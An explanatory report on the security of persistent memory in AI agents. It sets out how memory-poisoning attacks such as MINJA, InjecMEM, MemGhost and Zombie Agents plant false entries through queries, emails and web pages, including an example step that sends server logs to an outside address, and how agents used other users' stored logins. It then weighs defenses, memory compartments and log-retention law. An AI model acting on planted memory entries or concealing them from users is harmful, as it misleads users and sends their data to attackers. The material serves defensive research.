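Suppose an attacker publishes a web page that looks like ordinary advice on login faults but includes a harmful step, such as sending the server's logs to an outside address. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe a similar case. For the page to do lasting harm, five things have to happen:

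1. **Encounter:** The help desk agent opens the page while repairing Marta's login.
2. **Writing:** It saves the harmful step in its note on the repair.
3. **Survival:** The note outlasts any cleanups and rewrites.
4. **Retrieval:** Three weeks later somebody else can't log in, and the agent's search returns the note.
5. **Effect:** The agent follows the note and sends the logs.

By then the page may be gone, and the person asking for help has never seen it. Researchers can check that the harm comes from memory by running the first two stages and the last two in separate sessions. *ZoneClaw* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents like OpenClaw, tests agents this way. It restarts the agent in a fresh environment for the second session and carries over only the saved files, not the earlier conversation.

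### MINJA, InjecMEM and MemGhost

An attacker can plant memories in an agent without access to its memory files. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, presented an early attack, MINJA, that works just by asking the agent questions, provided that all its users share one memory. In one test, the attacker asked a medical agent about one patient and added hints that the data was now under another patient's ID. The agent followed the hints in its reasoning and saved the exchange as an example for later. The attacker then repeated this with fewer and fewer hints, until the saved questions looked normal. Another user who asked about the first patient could then get the second patient's prescription. MINJA stored its records in 98.2% of attempts on average and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8%.

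*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message. The message combines a passage on a chosen topic, which helps later searches find the entry, with a short string that steers the model's answer. Finding that string required full access to the agent's language model, mostly Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker could realistically have that access when the agent runs on a freely downloadable model.

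*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack for which the attacker needs only the victim's email address. A small model learns to write hostile emails by trying them on a simulated agent. An attack succeeded if the real agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this to the user, and acted on it in a later session. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, one email achieved all three in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the agent checked the inbox in the background, and in 75.0% when the user asked it to check. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%.

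Newer models may do better, but a low attack success rate on a general test of hostile instructions isn't very reassuring. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 1.0% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. MemGhost succeeded against the same model in 80.4% of background tests. The contest counted every attempt, presumably including many poor ones, and it measured harmful actions rather than false memories.

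### Why one attack has two success rates

InjecMEM's most striking result is that the agent gave the attacker's chosen answer 76.6% of the time once it had retrieved the planted entry. But on MemoryOS, the main memory system in the tests, the search returned that entry for only 46.5% of questions on the topic. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

0.465 × 0.766 = 0.356, or 35.6%

On MemGPT, another memory system, the same calculation gives 18.1%. The overall rate better estimates how often users would get the attacker's answer, but the conditional rate is more useful for choosing a defense. It shows that this model usually gave the attacker's answer once it had retrieved the planted entry, so most unsuccessful attacks failed before retrieval.

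The retrieval rate also fell as newer entries competed with the planted one. The search found the planted entry for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50 questions. If the attack remained as likely to succeed once the entry was retrieved, its overall success rate would fall from about 47% to 27% without any deletions.

MemGhost's 87.5% is also an overall rate, but the test starts with the email already in the inbox, so it doesn't account for spam filters. The researchers chose their cases by putting 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and keeping the 108 that changed its behavior. That makes the last stage, changing the agent's behavior, easier than it would be for an arbitrary false memory.

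OpenClaw also loads some of its memory files into every session, so the agent sees the entries in them without having to search. But MemGhost doesn't depend on this, since it still succeeded in 85.7% of background tests when OpenClaw used Mem0's searchable store instead. In GhostWriter, a similar attack through email and calendar entries, agents stored 98% of the planted memories but acted on only 60%, according to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications.

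### Attempts outside research

Businesses have already tried to plant memories in people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts for doing this from 31 companies, including a security vendor. The companies put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

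These were real attempts, but Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants stored the message or how many people got worse advice. Success varied by assistant, and some previously reported behavior no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. The companies were all legitimate businesses seeking publicity. There is no comparable public evidence of criminals harming someone through a planted memory. The worms that altered coding agents' settings in 2026 came close because they also used stored files to affect later sessions, but they changed configuration files rather than what the agents had learned.

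### What a time limit does to a planted entry

A time limit guarantees that an entry nobody renews will disappear, but the agent may use it first. Suppose requests that match the planted entry arrive at random, on average every *m* days, and the software deletes entries after *T* days. The chance that at least one such request arrives in time is:

1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)

| How often a matching request arrives | 1-day limit | 30-day limit | 365-day limit |
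|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Every two weeks | 7% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Once a year | 0.3% | 8% | 63% |

If staff have login faults every two weeks, deleting notes after 30 days does little to stop the agent from using a false repair note at least once. The limit protects rare tasks much better, but it also deletes correct notes, because it selects by age and not by accuracy. For a fault that happens once a year, the agent would have only an 8% chance of using a note before losing it, whether the note is correct or false.

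A time limit is better at preventing repeated harm. An agent that follows a false note every two weeks will do so about 26 times in a year, but only about twice if the note expires after 30 days. The limit would also work fairly well against the promotional messages planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons, because they require a user's click and don't renew themselves. ChatGPT's saved memories, however, have no expiry date.

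Forgetting can also help the attacker by removing the evidence against a false entry. Suppose the correct repair note is 40 days old and the planted one is five days old. A 30-day retention limit deletes the correct note and leaves only the planted one. Keeping staff-checked notes longer than unchecked ones would reduce this risk.

These are calculations, and experiments haven't settled how well time limits work in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested whether MemGhost's entries affected a later session, but didn't model what would happen to the entries over weeks of use.

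### Entries that outlast forgetting

Policies that favor frequently used entries, as OpenClaw's dreaming process does, could make planted memories more likely to persist. An attacker can write an entry to match as many searches as possible, and the software may then wrongly rate it as useful because it is retrieved often. Deleting entries that led to poor results would remove some planted ones, but not those that let the agent finish the user's task while also doing something harmful.

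*Zombie Agents* tests planted memory entries that renew themselves. In one experiment, the agent's memory had a fixed size and dropped its oldest text to make room for new text. Ordinary hostile instructions disappeared once the memory filled up. The Zombie Agents attack also made the agent return to the attacker's web page before each action, which put a new copy of the instructions into memory. The instructions were still there after each of more than 20 later tasks.

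With a searchable store, the attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary attacks. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were hostile. But Yang and colleagues first gave the agent 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to hostile pages, far more exposure than it would get from one unlucky search. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which are not among the strongest current models.

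A time limit on each entry doesn't stop this attack, because the copies are always new. Carrying over the original entry's deletion date works when software merges old notes, but here the agent has visited the page again, so the system would have to record that the old entry prompted the visit. LinEra's strict rule, which treats everything in the model's context as a parent of what it writes, would record that link, but applying it to time limits would make many harmless entries expire early. Blocking the attacker's page is simpler, once someone has identified it.

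Rewriting memories before storing them helped more than deleting old ones. The Zombie Agents attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored raw history, about 12% when it stored reflections on its work, and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. Three defenses that changed the agent's prompt left the rate above 60%. But summarizing removes strange instructions more reliably than plausible falsehoods. MemGhost plants facts and preferences that read like ordinary memories, so a good summary might well keep them.

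### Controls before and after writing

Microsoft tells developers to treat a retrieved memory as something to consider, without assuming it is true. Its guidance covers the whole life of a memory but cites no experiments. The table compares Microsoft's main recommendations for countering memory poisoning with the closest available evidence.

| Recommendation | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Scan content when storing and retrieving it | Some, but common filters missed most attacks |
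| Confirm that the user intended the agent to remember it | No direct test |
| Label each entry with its source, time, identity and model version | No test showing that labels are enough, and some evidence that attackers can get around them |
| Tell users when the agent creates a memory | Indirect support from MemGhost |
| Keep enough history to undo changes | No direct test |

Tian and colleagues tested four filters on retrieved entries. Three of them lowered InjecMEM's overall success rate only from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. These filters read a shortened version of each entry, so they may sometimes have missed the harmful part, which came after a long passage on the topic. The fourth filter rejected statistically unusual text. At the setting that stopped every attack, it also rejected 71.8% of harmless entries.

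A better filter would still have trouble with entries that look harmless when the agent stores them. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) describes entries that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular request activates them. Checking again at retrieval therefore makes sense, because the software can then examine the combined entries and the request.

Requiring a person's approval before the software saves anything from an email or web page could prevent more attacks, because it doesn't depend on recognizing hostile text. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a weaker check. Microsoft says it looks for mismatches between an explicit memory write and what the user asked for, but gives no success rate. AgentDoG, another program that compares an agent's actions with the user's task, missed 93% of MemGhost attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude-based agent.

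Who gives the approval also matters. The agents in MINJA decide what to save using feedback from the person who made the request, and that person may be the attacker. At a help desk with a shared memory, someone else should approve any note that will affect other people's repairs. Approving every note would be tiresome, so the company could start with notes based on outside material.

Provenance labels let the company treat such notes differently depending on their source. A repair note from an unknown website could expire after a week unless staff confirm it, while one from the manufacturer's manual could stay. If the website proves hostile, staff can search for everything the agent learned from it. But the source can get lost when the agent summarizes an entry, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several false sources seem to confirm it. Promptfoo's *Deleted agent memory persists in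 live execution state* summarizes research in which attacks using these methods worked even against systems that tracked provenance.

Telling users about new memories has the best experimental support, though the evidence is indirect. When users asked OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, MemGhost's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behavior in 48.2%. The attack mostly failed because the agent's reply revealed it, so the user would have to notice and delete the entry. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19.6% of attacks still succeeded. A notice sent by the memory software would be harder to suppress and would also cover background work.

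If these controls fail, the company can restore the memory to an earlier state, but it has to know when the attack began, and it loses everything the agent has learned since. Restoring an old copy can also bring back erased personal data. Good provenance records would let the company remove only the planted entry and what the agent derived from it. Copilot's audit logs record when a memory changes, but Microsoft describes tracing a memory from its source to its later effects as a goal. The company also has to block the original source, or the agent may pick up the same entry again.

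### What OpenClaw's maintainers count as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that rely only on hostile instructions, unless they bypass a permission, login or sandbox restriction. MemGhost uses the agent's normal ability to edit its own notes, so the policy probably excludes it. OpenClaw did issue a security advisory when a manipulated model could save unsafe settings that survived a restart, because the changes crossed a boundary the software was supposed to enforce. The advisory is listed in OSV, a public vulnerability database.

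This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since a developer can fix a broken permission check but can't write a patch that makes a model recognize every lie. But it leaves much of the protection to users. OpenClaw advises them to have a separate agent with restricted tools read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent. Starting a new session for each email isn't enough, because the agent can still access the workspace where the memory files are.

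## Should memory be divided between users, tasks and tools?

OpenClaw advises users to have a separate agent read untrusted mail, so that one hostile email cannot reach everything. A company can divide an agent's memory for the same reason, into compartments that only a given user, task, agent or tool can reach. A theft or mistake in one compartment then exposes only part of the memory.

The AEPD illustrates the danger of undivided memory with a customer service agent that stores every case together. A customer could use hostile instructions to learn about other customers or the employees who work with the agent. Marta's help desk could divide its memory in several ways, each of which would limit the damage from different kinds of theft.

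| Memory divided by | Example | Theft it contains | Theft it doesn't contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only Marta's sessions can reach entries about her | Her deputy, Jon, asks the agent why she was away | A malicious tool runs in Marta's own session |
| Project | Printer repairs can't reach notes on the payroll upgrade | A printer contractor asks about payroll | Someone takes over the account of an employee on both projects |
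| Agent role | The agent that orders equipment can't read repair notes | A fake invoice tricks the ordering agent | A hostile web page tricks the repair agent |
| Sensitivity | Known weaknesses are in a store that staff must unlock | A thief copies the ordinary notes | A thief gets the account of someone who can unlock it |

A company can combine these divisions. Marta's preferences could go in a compartment for her sessions, and a repair note that mentions no one could go in a compartment that all repair sessions share.

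Dividing memory by role works less well if the agents can question each other. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues planted private information in one agent's memory and had an attacker try to extract it over several rounds of conversation between agents. How much leaked depended on how the agents were connected.

### How strong is the boundary?

The same compartment can be easy or hard to break into, depending on what enforces it.

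| Boundary | An attacker tricks the model | The search software has a bug | A thief copies the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction telling the model to ignore other people's entries | May fail | Makes no difference, because the model already sees everything | No protection |
| A filter in the search software | Holds | May fail | No protection |
| Separate stores, each with its own key | Holds | Usually holds | Protects the stores whose keys the thief doesn't have |

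Encrypting each compartment with its own key helps only if a thief can't take the keys along with the data. The infostealer that took one user's OpenClaw memory files also took a token and a private key from the same machine, so encryption keys stored beside the files would probably have been stolen too. If one server holds all the keys, an intruder who controls it can open every compartment. The company could have a separate system release each compartment's key only when its user logs in, but an intruder who stayed for weeks might still copy the compartments one by one as people used them.

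Filtering a shared memory store by owner costs less to run than keeping many separate stores, and it can stop one user from getting another's information by asking the agent. It works only if every entry records the correct owner and every route into the store checks the owner.

### When users share one store

Lin and colleagues summarize MemLeak, an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues (2026) that put the memories of several invented users in one pool. Searches for one user returned entries belonging to others. Any of three controls could block this: a separate partition for each user, a filter on the owner's label during the search, or a check of the owner before the results reached the model. A different 2026 paper, also called *MemLeak*, is about whether agents can recover forgotten facts from stored images.

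Retrieving another user's entry doesn't always lead to harm, so in *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and harm separately. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, put 763 past logins in a shared store, and had the search return five entries per task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the results included somebody else's login. That figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of settings for writing and searching entries, and only dividing the store by user reduced it to zero.

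The agents rarely used these logins. With the notes as first written, DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in at most three of 60 runs. To make mistakes more likely, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login. The table shows how many of 35 runs involved the wrong account under different descriptions of the same login, for four of the seven models tested.

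| How the memory described the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Sol | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own record, with no owner named | 31 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| The same, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 10 | 28 |
| The same, plus a warning that some sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 | 0 | 23 |
| A note on an earlier session, with no owner named | 9 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
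| A note on an earlier session for a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The warning worked almost perfectly with two of these models but poorly with gpt-oss-120b, so an instruction should not be the only boundary. Naming the owner in the note was much more reliable. Across the two sets of tasks, it reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. Much of the misuse returned when the researchers wrote the wrong owner's name, so the software should take the name from the user's login rather than let the model guess it.

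When the memory was correct to begin with, naming owners led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks. A thief could also use the names to see whose account each password opened, so naming owners does not replace keeping passwords out of memory.

Checking only whether the agent finished its task would miss many of these mistakes. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check after using another person's account. In one of them, it used somebody else's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted.

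Memory software has had bugs in the boundaries between users and between groups of agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that divided memory between groups of agents. An agent could still fetch another group's entry if it had the entry's ID, because the fetch function checked only whether the entry belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, and all 36 attempts to repeat the cross-group fetch then failed. In *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), a system called AgentMemory failed the test of separation between users. According to a later bug report, its shared search function had left out the filter for agents.

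A memory derived from another record can lose the information about who owns it. In software described by *Entity-Collision* (2026), a user's remark about a meeting was turned into a separate "fact" with a blank owner field. The software treated entries without an owner as open to everyone. The developers caught this before it exposed any outside users, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original record. A summary that draws on several people's records needs a stricter rule, and the safe choice is to show it only to people who may see all of its sources.

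A boundary can also work as designed and still be too wide. Suppose Marta's company hires an outside firm whose technicians are allowed to see 12 clients' data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a system that confines an agent to the data its credential permits. With such a technician's credential, the agent could read all 12 clients' data, even in a session about one client. The system's logs record which tables the agent read but not which client it selected, so a search for the wrong client would look the same in the logs as a correct one.

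### When the people involved change

Labelling each memory with a single owner works badly for conversations between several people. If Marta tells the agent about her sick leave in a chat with her manager, Inés, that memory belongs to both of them, but neither would expect the agent to mention it in a chat that includes Jon.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for this. The software records who was present when it stored an entry, and calls these people the entry's audience, *A*. When the agent later prepares an answer for a group of viewers, *V*, it may use the entry only if:

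*V* ⊆ *A*

The agent can use a memory entry only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to the entry's original audience. It can use Marta's remark when talking to her alone or to her and Inés, but not once Jon joins. The rule also applies across channels, so when Marta writes to the agent privately, it can use something the three of them discussed in a group chat. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public entries. It selects the entries before the model sees anything, so an attacker can't change the selection by manipulating the model.

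The rule also limits how far planted memories can spread. A false entry planted in one conversation can still mislead that conversation's audience, but it can't reach anyone else.

In tests on 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden entry reached the model's context. That result follows from the rule, as Liu acknowledges, so it mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly. The rule depends on the messaging service identifying the participants correctly. Some summaries combined facts from several audiences without recording which audience each fact came from, and the system withheld those summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

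Liu's rule sometimes blocks information that everyone in a chat already knows. If Marta tells Inés and Jon about her illness in separate chats, the agent can't mention it when all three are together. Liu accepts this because working out who already knows what would require the software to interpret the content, which could cause new leaks.

A recorded audience also doesn't change when somebody changes jobs, so under this rule alone, Jon could still retrieve old payroll discussions after moving to another department. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system by Rezazadeh and colleagues, is better suited to that problem. Lin and colleagues describe it as tracking which people and agents may use which resources as permissions change over time. It filters and redacts the shared memory accordingly. If the company removed Jon's access to payroll, his next session should no longer retrieve the payroll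 notes. But the system takes the permissions as given, so it would keep showing him the notes until somebody updated his permissions.

Lin and colleagues suggest testing such changes by running three versions of the same history, in which a colleague keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. In the last version, the agent may remember having refused the colleague and keep refusing after the company has restored access, an error that a simple security test would miss. The researchers don't report results from this test.

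### The right person in the wrong setting

Liu's rule would allow the agent to bring up Marta's sick leave in a private chat with Inés, because Inés was there when Marta mentioned it. That is fine if Inés is arranging cover for Marta's work, but not if Inés is deciding whom to promote. Access control that checks only who is asking can't distinguish these cases.

Goel and colleagues define privacy as contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Marta told Inés about her health so that Inés could arrange cover. When the agent raises it with Inés in a discussion about promotion, the information and the recipient are the same, but the terms have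 changed.

The same problem arises when an agent serves only one person. Marta's personal assistant might need her medical history to fill in an insurance claim and her salary to apply for a loan. Because both are her own data, dividing memory only by user would not stop the assistant from including her medical history in the loan application or her salary in the insurance claim.

CIMemories, a benchmark published by Mireshghallah and colleagues in 2025, tests whether models withhold personal details when sharing them would be inappropriate. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives a model an invented user's profile and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each detail is labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models revealed up to 69% of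 the details they should have withheld. That is the highest rate among the models originally tested, so it isn't typical and may not hold for newer models.

Training can reduce these violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents SELFCI, a method in which a model first writes reasons why each detail should or shouldn't be shared in a given task. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for sharing what the task needs and the other given the reasons for withholding the rest. The model learns to give answers to which both teachers assign high probability.

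The researchers tested this on CIMemories with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the details at least once, while the trained model stayed below 5%. These figures are cumulative, so they don't show what share of answers contained a violation. A cumulative measure is useful for a persistent agent because a landlord who has read about Marta's illness will still know about it even if the next email doesn't mention it.

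The improvement was much smaller in PrivacyLens, a test with agents that use tools, where training reduced the leakage rate only from 56.6% to 47.1%. The researchers checked only final answers, so they could have missed private details in tool calls or new memories. Training can also increase leakage. *Privacy Collapse* warns that a model trained to be more helpful may volunteer an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

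Dividing one user's memories by subject also seems to help. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorting the same memories into fixed subject groups reduced leaks between subjects in six of seven leading models, and groups that changed with the content reduced them in all seven. The model could still see all the memories, which were only rearranged. If the software retrieved only the relevant group, it should also be harder for the agent to combine harmless notes into a secret, as in Yang and colleagues' MemJoin test, provided those notes were in different groups.

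### The rule of two

Compartments can also prevent dangerous combinations of abilities. The AEPD guidance includes a "rule of 2", which Google's Chromium browser project formulated in 2021 for browser security and others have since adapted for agents. Under this rule, an agent should never do all three of the following at once:

- process information that the organization doesn't control
- access sensitive information
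- act automatically, without human supervision

This rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it covers any unsupervised action, not just sending data out. In the AEPD's example of an agent that answers email, changing long-term memory counts as an action. So an agent with no way to send a message could still break the rule if it read a stranger's email, had access to sensitive memories and saved new ones without supervision.

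| Help desk session | Outside text | Sensitive memory | Unsupervised action | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a fault on the web and saves advice | Yes | No | Yes | Block access to sensitive memories |
| Answers an outside email about a payroll problem | Yes | Yes | No | Have a person approve every reply and new memory |
| Repairs the directory connector using internal notes | No | Yes | Yes | Make sure the notes and other inputs are trustworthy |
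| Reads email, searches all memory and saves lessons by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Don't allow it |

Persistent memory creates a loophole if the company applies the rule to each session separately. Suppose an agent without access to sensitive memories reads a hostile web page and saves a false repair note. In a later session, the agent retrieves that note while it has access to the staff directory and can act by itself. Each session appears to combine only two of the abilities, but the second combines all three because the note contains untrusted text.

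To close the loophole, the software has to treat a memory as untrusted as long as its source is untrusted. Notes based on outside websites could go in a separate compartment that sessions with sensitive access can't search until someone has checked the notes. Summaries of those notes would have to stay there too.

The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity and says that data protection requires more. For example, an agent could tell Inés about Marta's illness during a promotion decision and still fully comply with the rule, because the disclosure need not involve any outside text.

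### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback is lost learning. If the agent learns in Marta's session that the connector must restart before the login service, it can't help Jon with the same fault unless the lesson leaves her compartment. A company can share the procedure without identifying the person, but sometimes the procedure itself reveals confidential information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". A colleague who asks what the group is doing could then learn about that scientist's unpublished work.

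*Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes sharing lessons selectively by giving each combination of user and agent its own view of the shared memory. In one version, the software copies only the files in that view into the isolated environment where the agent works, so the agent can search freely without reaching anything else. The accompanying benchmark measures both how well agents do their tasks and what their memory retains and leaks. A company should measure both, because a memory that shares nothing would score perfectly on privacy even though it passes on no lessons.

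Copying a useful note into several compartments reduces the learning lost by separating them, but makes the note harder to maintain. If 12 projects each have a copy of the connector repair note, someone has to correct all 12 when the procedure changes and delete all 12 if the original turns out to be planted. A single shared note that other compartments can read but not change is easier to manage, but its contents can leak from any of those compartments.

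Administrators also have to decide who belongs in each compartment and update this when people change jobs. Their own access needs limits too. In the software described in *memorywire* (2026), a reviewer working on one agent's memories can't approve or delete another agent's by guessing an ID. But all reviewers use the same access token, so the software can't restrict different reviewers to different agents.

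A tool can still extract what is in the compartments it works with, as SPORE's malicious tool did with a single user's memories. Suppose the help desk has 1,000 entries in ten equal compartments, one for each project. A malicious tool that only one project uses could extract at most 100 entries, but a malicious ticketing system that all ten use could eventually extract all 1,000. The company should therefore pay most attention to tools that work across compartments. A compartment for the most sensitive entries also needs particular care, because it puts the entries a thief would most want in one place.

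### Project memory in current products

Some products already divide memory by project. In 2025, OpenAI added a project-only option to ChatGPT that stops chats in a project from using memories from outside it, and Anthropic gave each Claude project a separate memory. Marta could use such a setting to keep questions about her health apart from her payroll work. The assistant would then be less likely to mention one while helping with the other, but someone who got into her account could still open both projects.

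Developers who build their own agents have more choice. According to Liu, the memory tools from LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta can separate entries by user, agent, session or namespace (a named section of the store). A developer could give each project its own namespace, but would have to make sure that every search specifies the right one. Azure SRE Agent ranks past sessions on the same resource first, which is a weaker separation because other entries are less likely to appear but are not excluded.

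OpenClaw controls who may talk to the agent, but Liu describes it as using one global memory for all those conversations. That is reasonable when only one person uses the agent. But if Marta allowed Jon to talk to her agent, it could draw on her private conversations when answering him.

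## What must be kept even when forgetting would be safer?

Deleting old records leaves less for a thief to steal, but after a break-in those records may be the only way to find out what happened. A company has four main reasons to keep some of them:

- **Investigating an intrusion:** Staff need to know how the intruder got in, what they read and what they changed.
- **Explaining an action:** If the agent mentions Marta's sick leave to Jon, she can reasonably ask why. Repeating Jon's request may not give the answer, because the model can respond differently and its memory may have changed.
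- **Restoring a damaged memory:** To undo an attack on the memory store, the company may need an earlier copy of it.
- **Meeting legal duties:** A law or a court order can require records that the company would rather delete.

None of these reasons requires the agent itself to remember anything, so the company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping evidence where the agent can't search it. The company still has to decide how long to keep that evidence and how detailed it needs to be.

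### A break-in found on day 60

Suppose Marta's company deletes its agent's logs after 30 days, and an attacker uses a web page to plant a false repair note.

| Day | What happens | Oldest log the company still has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads the page and saves the false note | Day 0 or earlier |
| 21 | The agent follows the note and sends the login server's logs to an outside address | Day 0 or earlier |
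| 31 | The software has deleted the record of the agent reading the page | Day 1 |
| 52 | The software has deleted the record of the agent sending the logs | Day 22 |
| 60 | Security staff notice someone using a stolen password | Day 30 |

On day 60, the company can see what the intruder has done since day 30, but not how the password leaked. If the false note is still in memory, staff may suspect it, but they can't tell where it came from. If memory entries also have a 30-day limit, the note is gone too.

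If a company keeps logs for *L* days and discovers an intrusion after *D* days, it has lost the logs from the first *D* − *L* days of the intrusion. The table applies this to the dwell times from Mandiant's investigations, with day 60 added.

| Logs kept for | Found after 14 days | 60 days | 122 days | 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days lost | 30 | 92 | 363 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
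| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Thirty days of records is enough for the typical intrusion. When an intruder stays longer, the lost days are always the earliest ones, which are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

Tracing planted memories requires keeping records even longer. If the agent keeps repair notes for a year, a false note could cause harm eleven months after the agent saved it. The company should therefore keep a record of each note's source for as long as the note or anything derived from it exists, plus time for an investigation.

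### How long the law requires

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organization using it each to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. Both must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. A separate Digital Omnibus on data rules is still under negotiation. The Act's high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems with certain listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

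An agent that only helps staff log in probably isn't high-risk, but one designed to help Inés decide whom to promote probably would be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes promotion decisions.

Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years. TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* says companies often keep their logs for the same period, but the Act doesn't require this. Keeping logs that contain names for ten years would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

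*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), White House budget office memorandum M-26-14, requires US federal agencies to keep their security logs immediately searchable for at least six months. The logs must also remain retrievable for at least a year, though agencies may first have to copy them out of an archive.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Minimum period | Status |
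|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Six months | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| M-26-14 | US federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them | Searchable for six months, retrievable for twelve | In force since May 2026, with staged deadlines |
| M-21-31 | US federal agencies | Twelve months in active storage, then eighteen in cold storage | Rescinded in May 2026 |

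The current US memorandum exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence systems. Its log requirements are also not entirely consistent. The baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but the maturity level agencies must reach by about mid-2027 requires only three.

GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* gives the older periods and says most agencies never reached the old rule's highest level. Vought writes that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. So the US government shortened its own retention periods even though its purpose was security.

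Neither rule binds Marta's help desk directly, but a private company could still use them as a guide. CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators to measure themselves against its accompanying technical guide, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

### When a court stops deletion

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence that it had reproduced their articles.

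In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang (2025), *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In January, she had refused to make OpenAI keep everything and had asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would set those chats aside without a court order, and the publishers in the case had argued that it was deleting a significant number. A district judge upheld the order in June (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025)).

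OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains who was affected:

| Customers | Did OpenAI have to keep their deleted data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| Developers using OpenAI's models through its API | Yes, unless they had a zero data retention agreement |
| API customers with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI never stored their requests or answers |
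| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored data, which dates from April to September 2025.

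OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it was legally required to keep them, so complying with the order didn't break the promise. But someone who deleted a chat in May 2025 might reasonably have expected it to be gone by July. If Marta had told ChatGPT Plus about her sick leave and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it until late September, when the exception for European data took effect. It would have had to keep a similar user's chat in the United States for longer.

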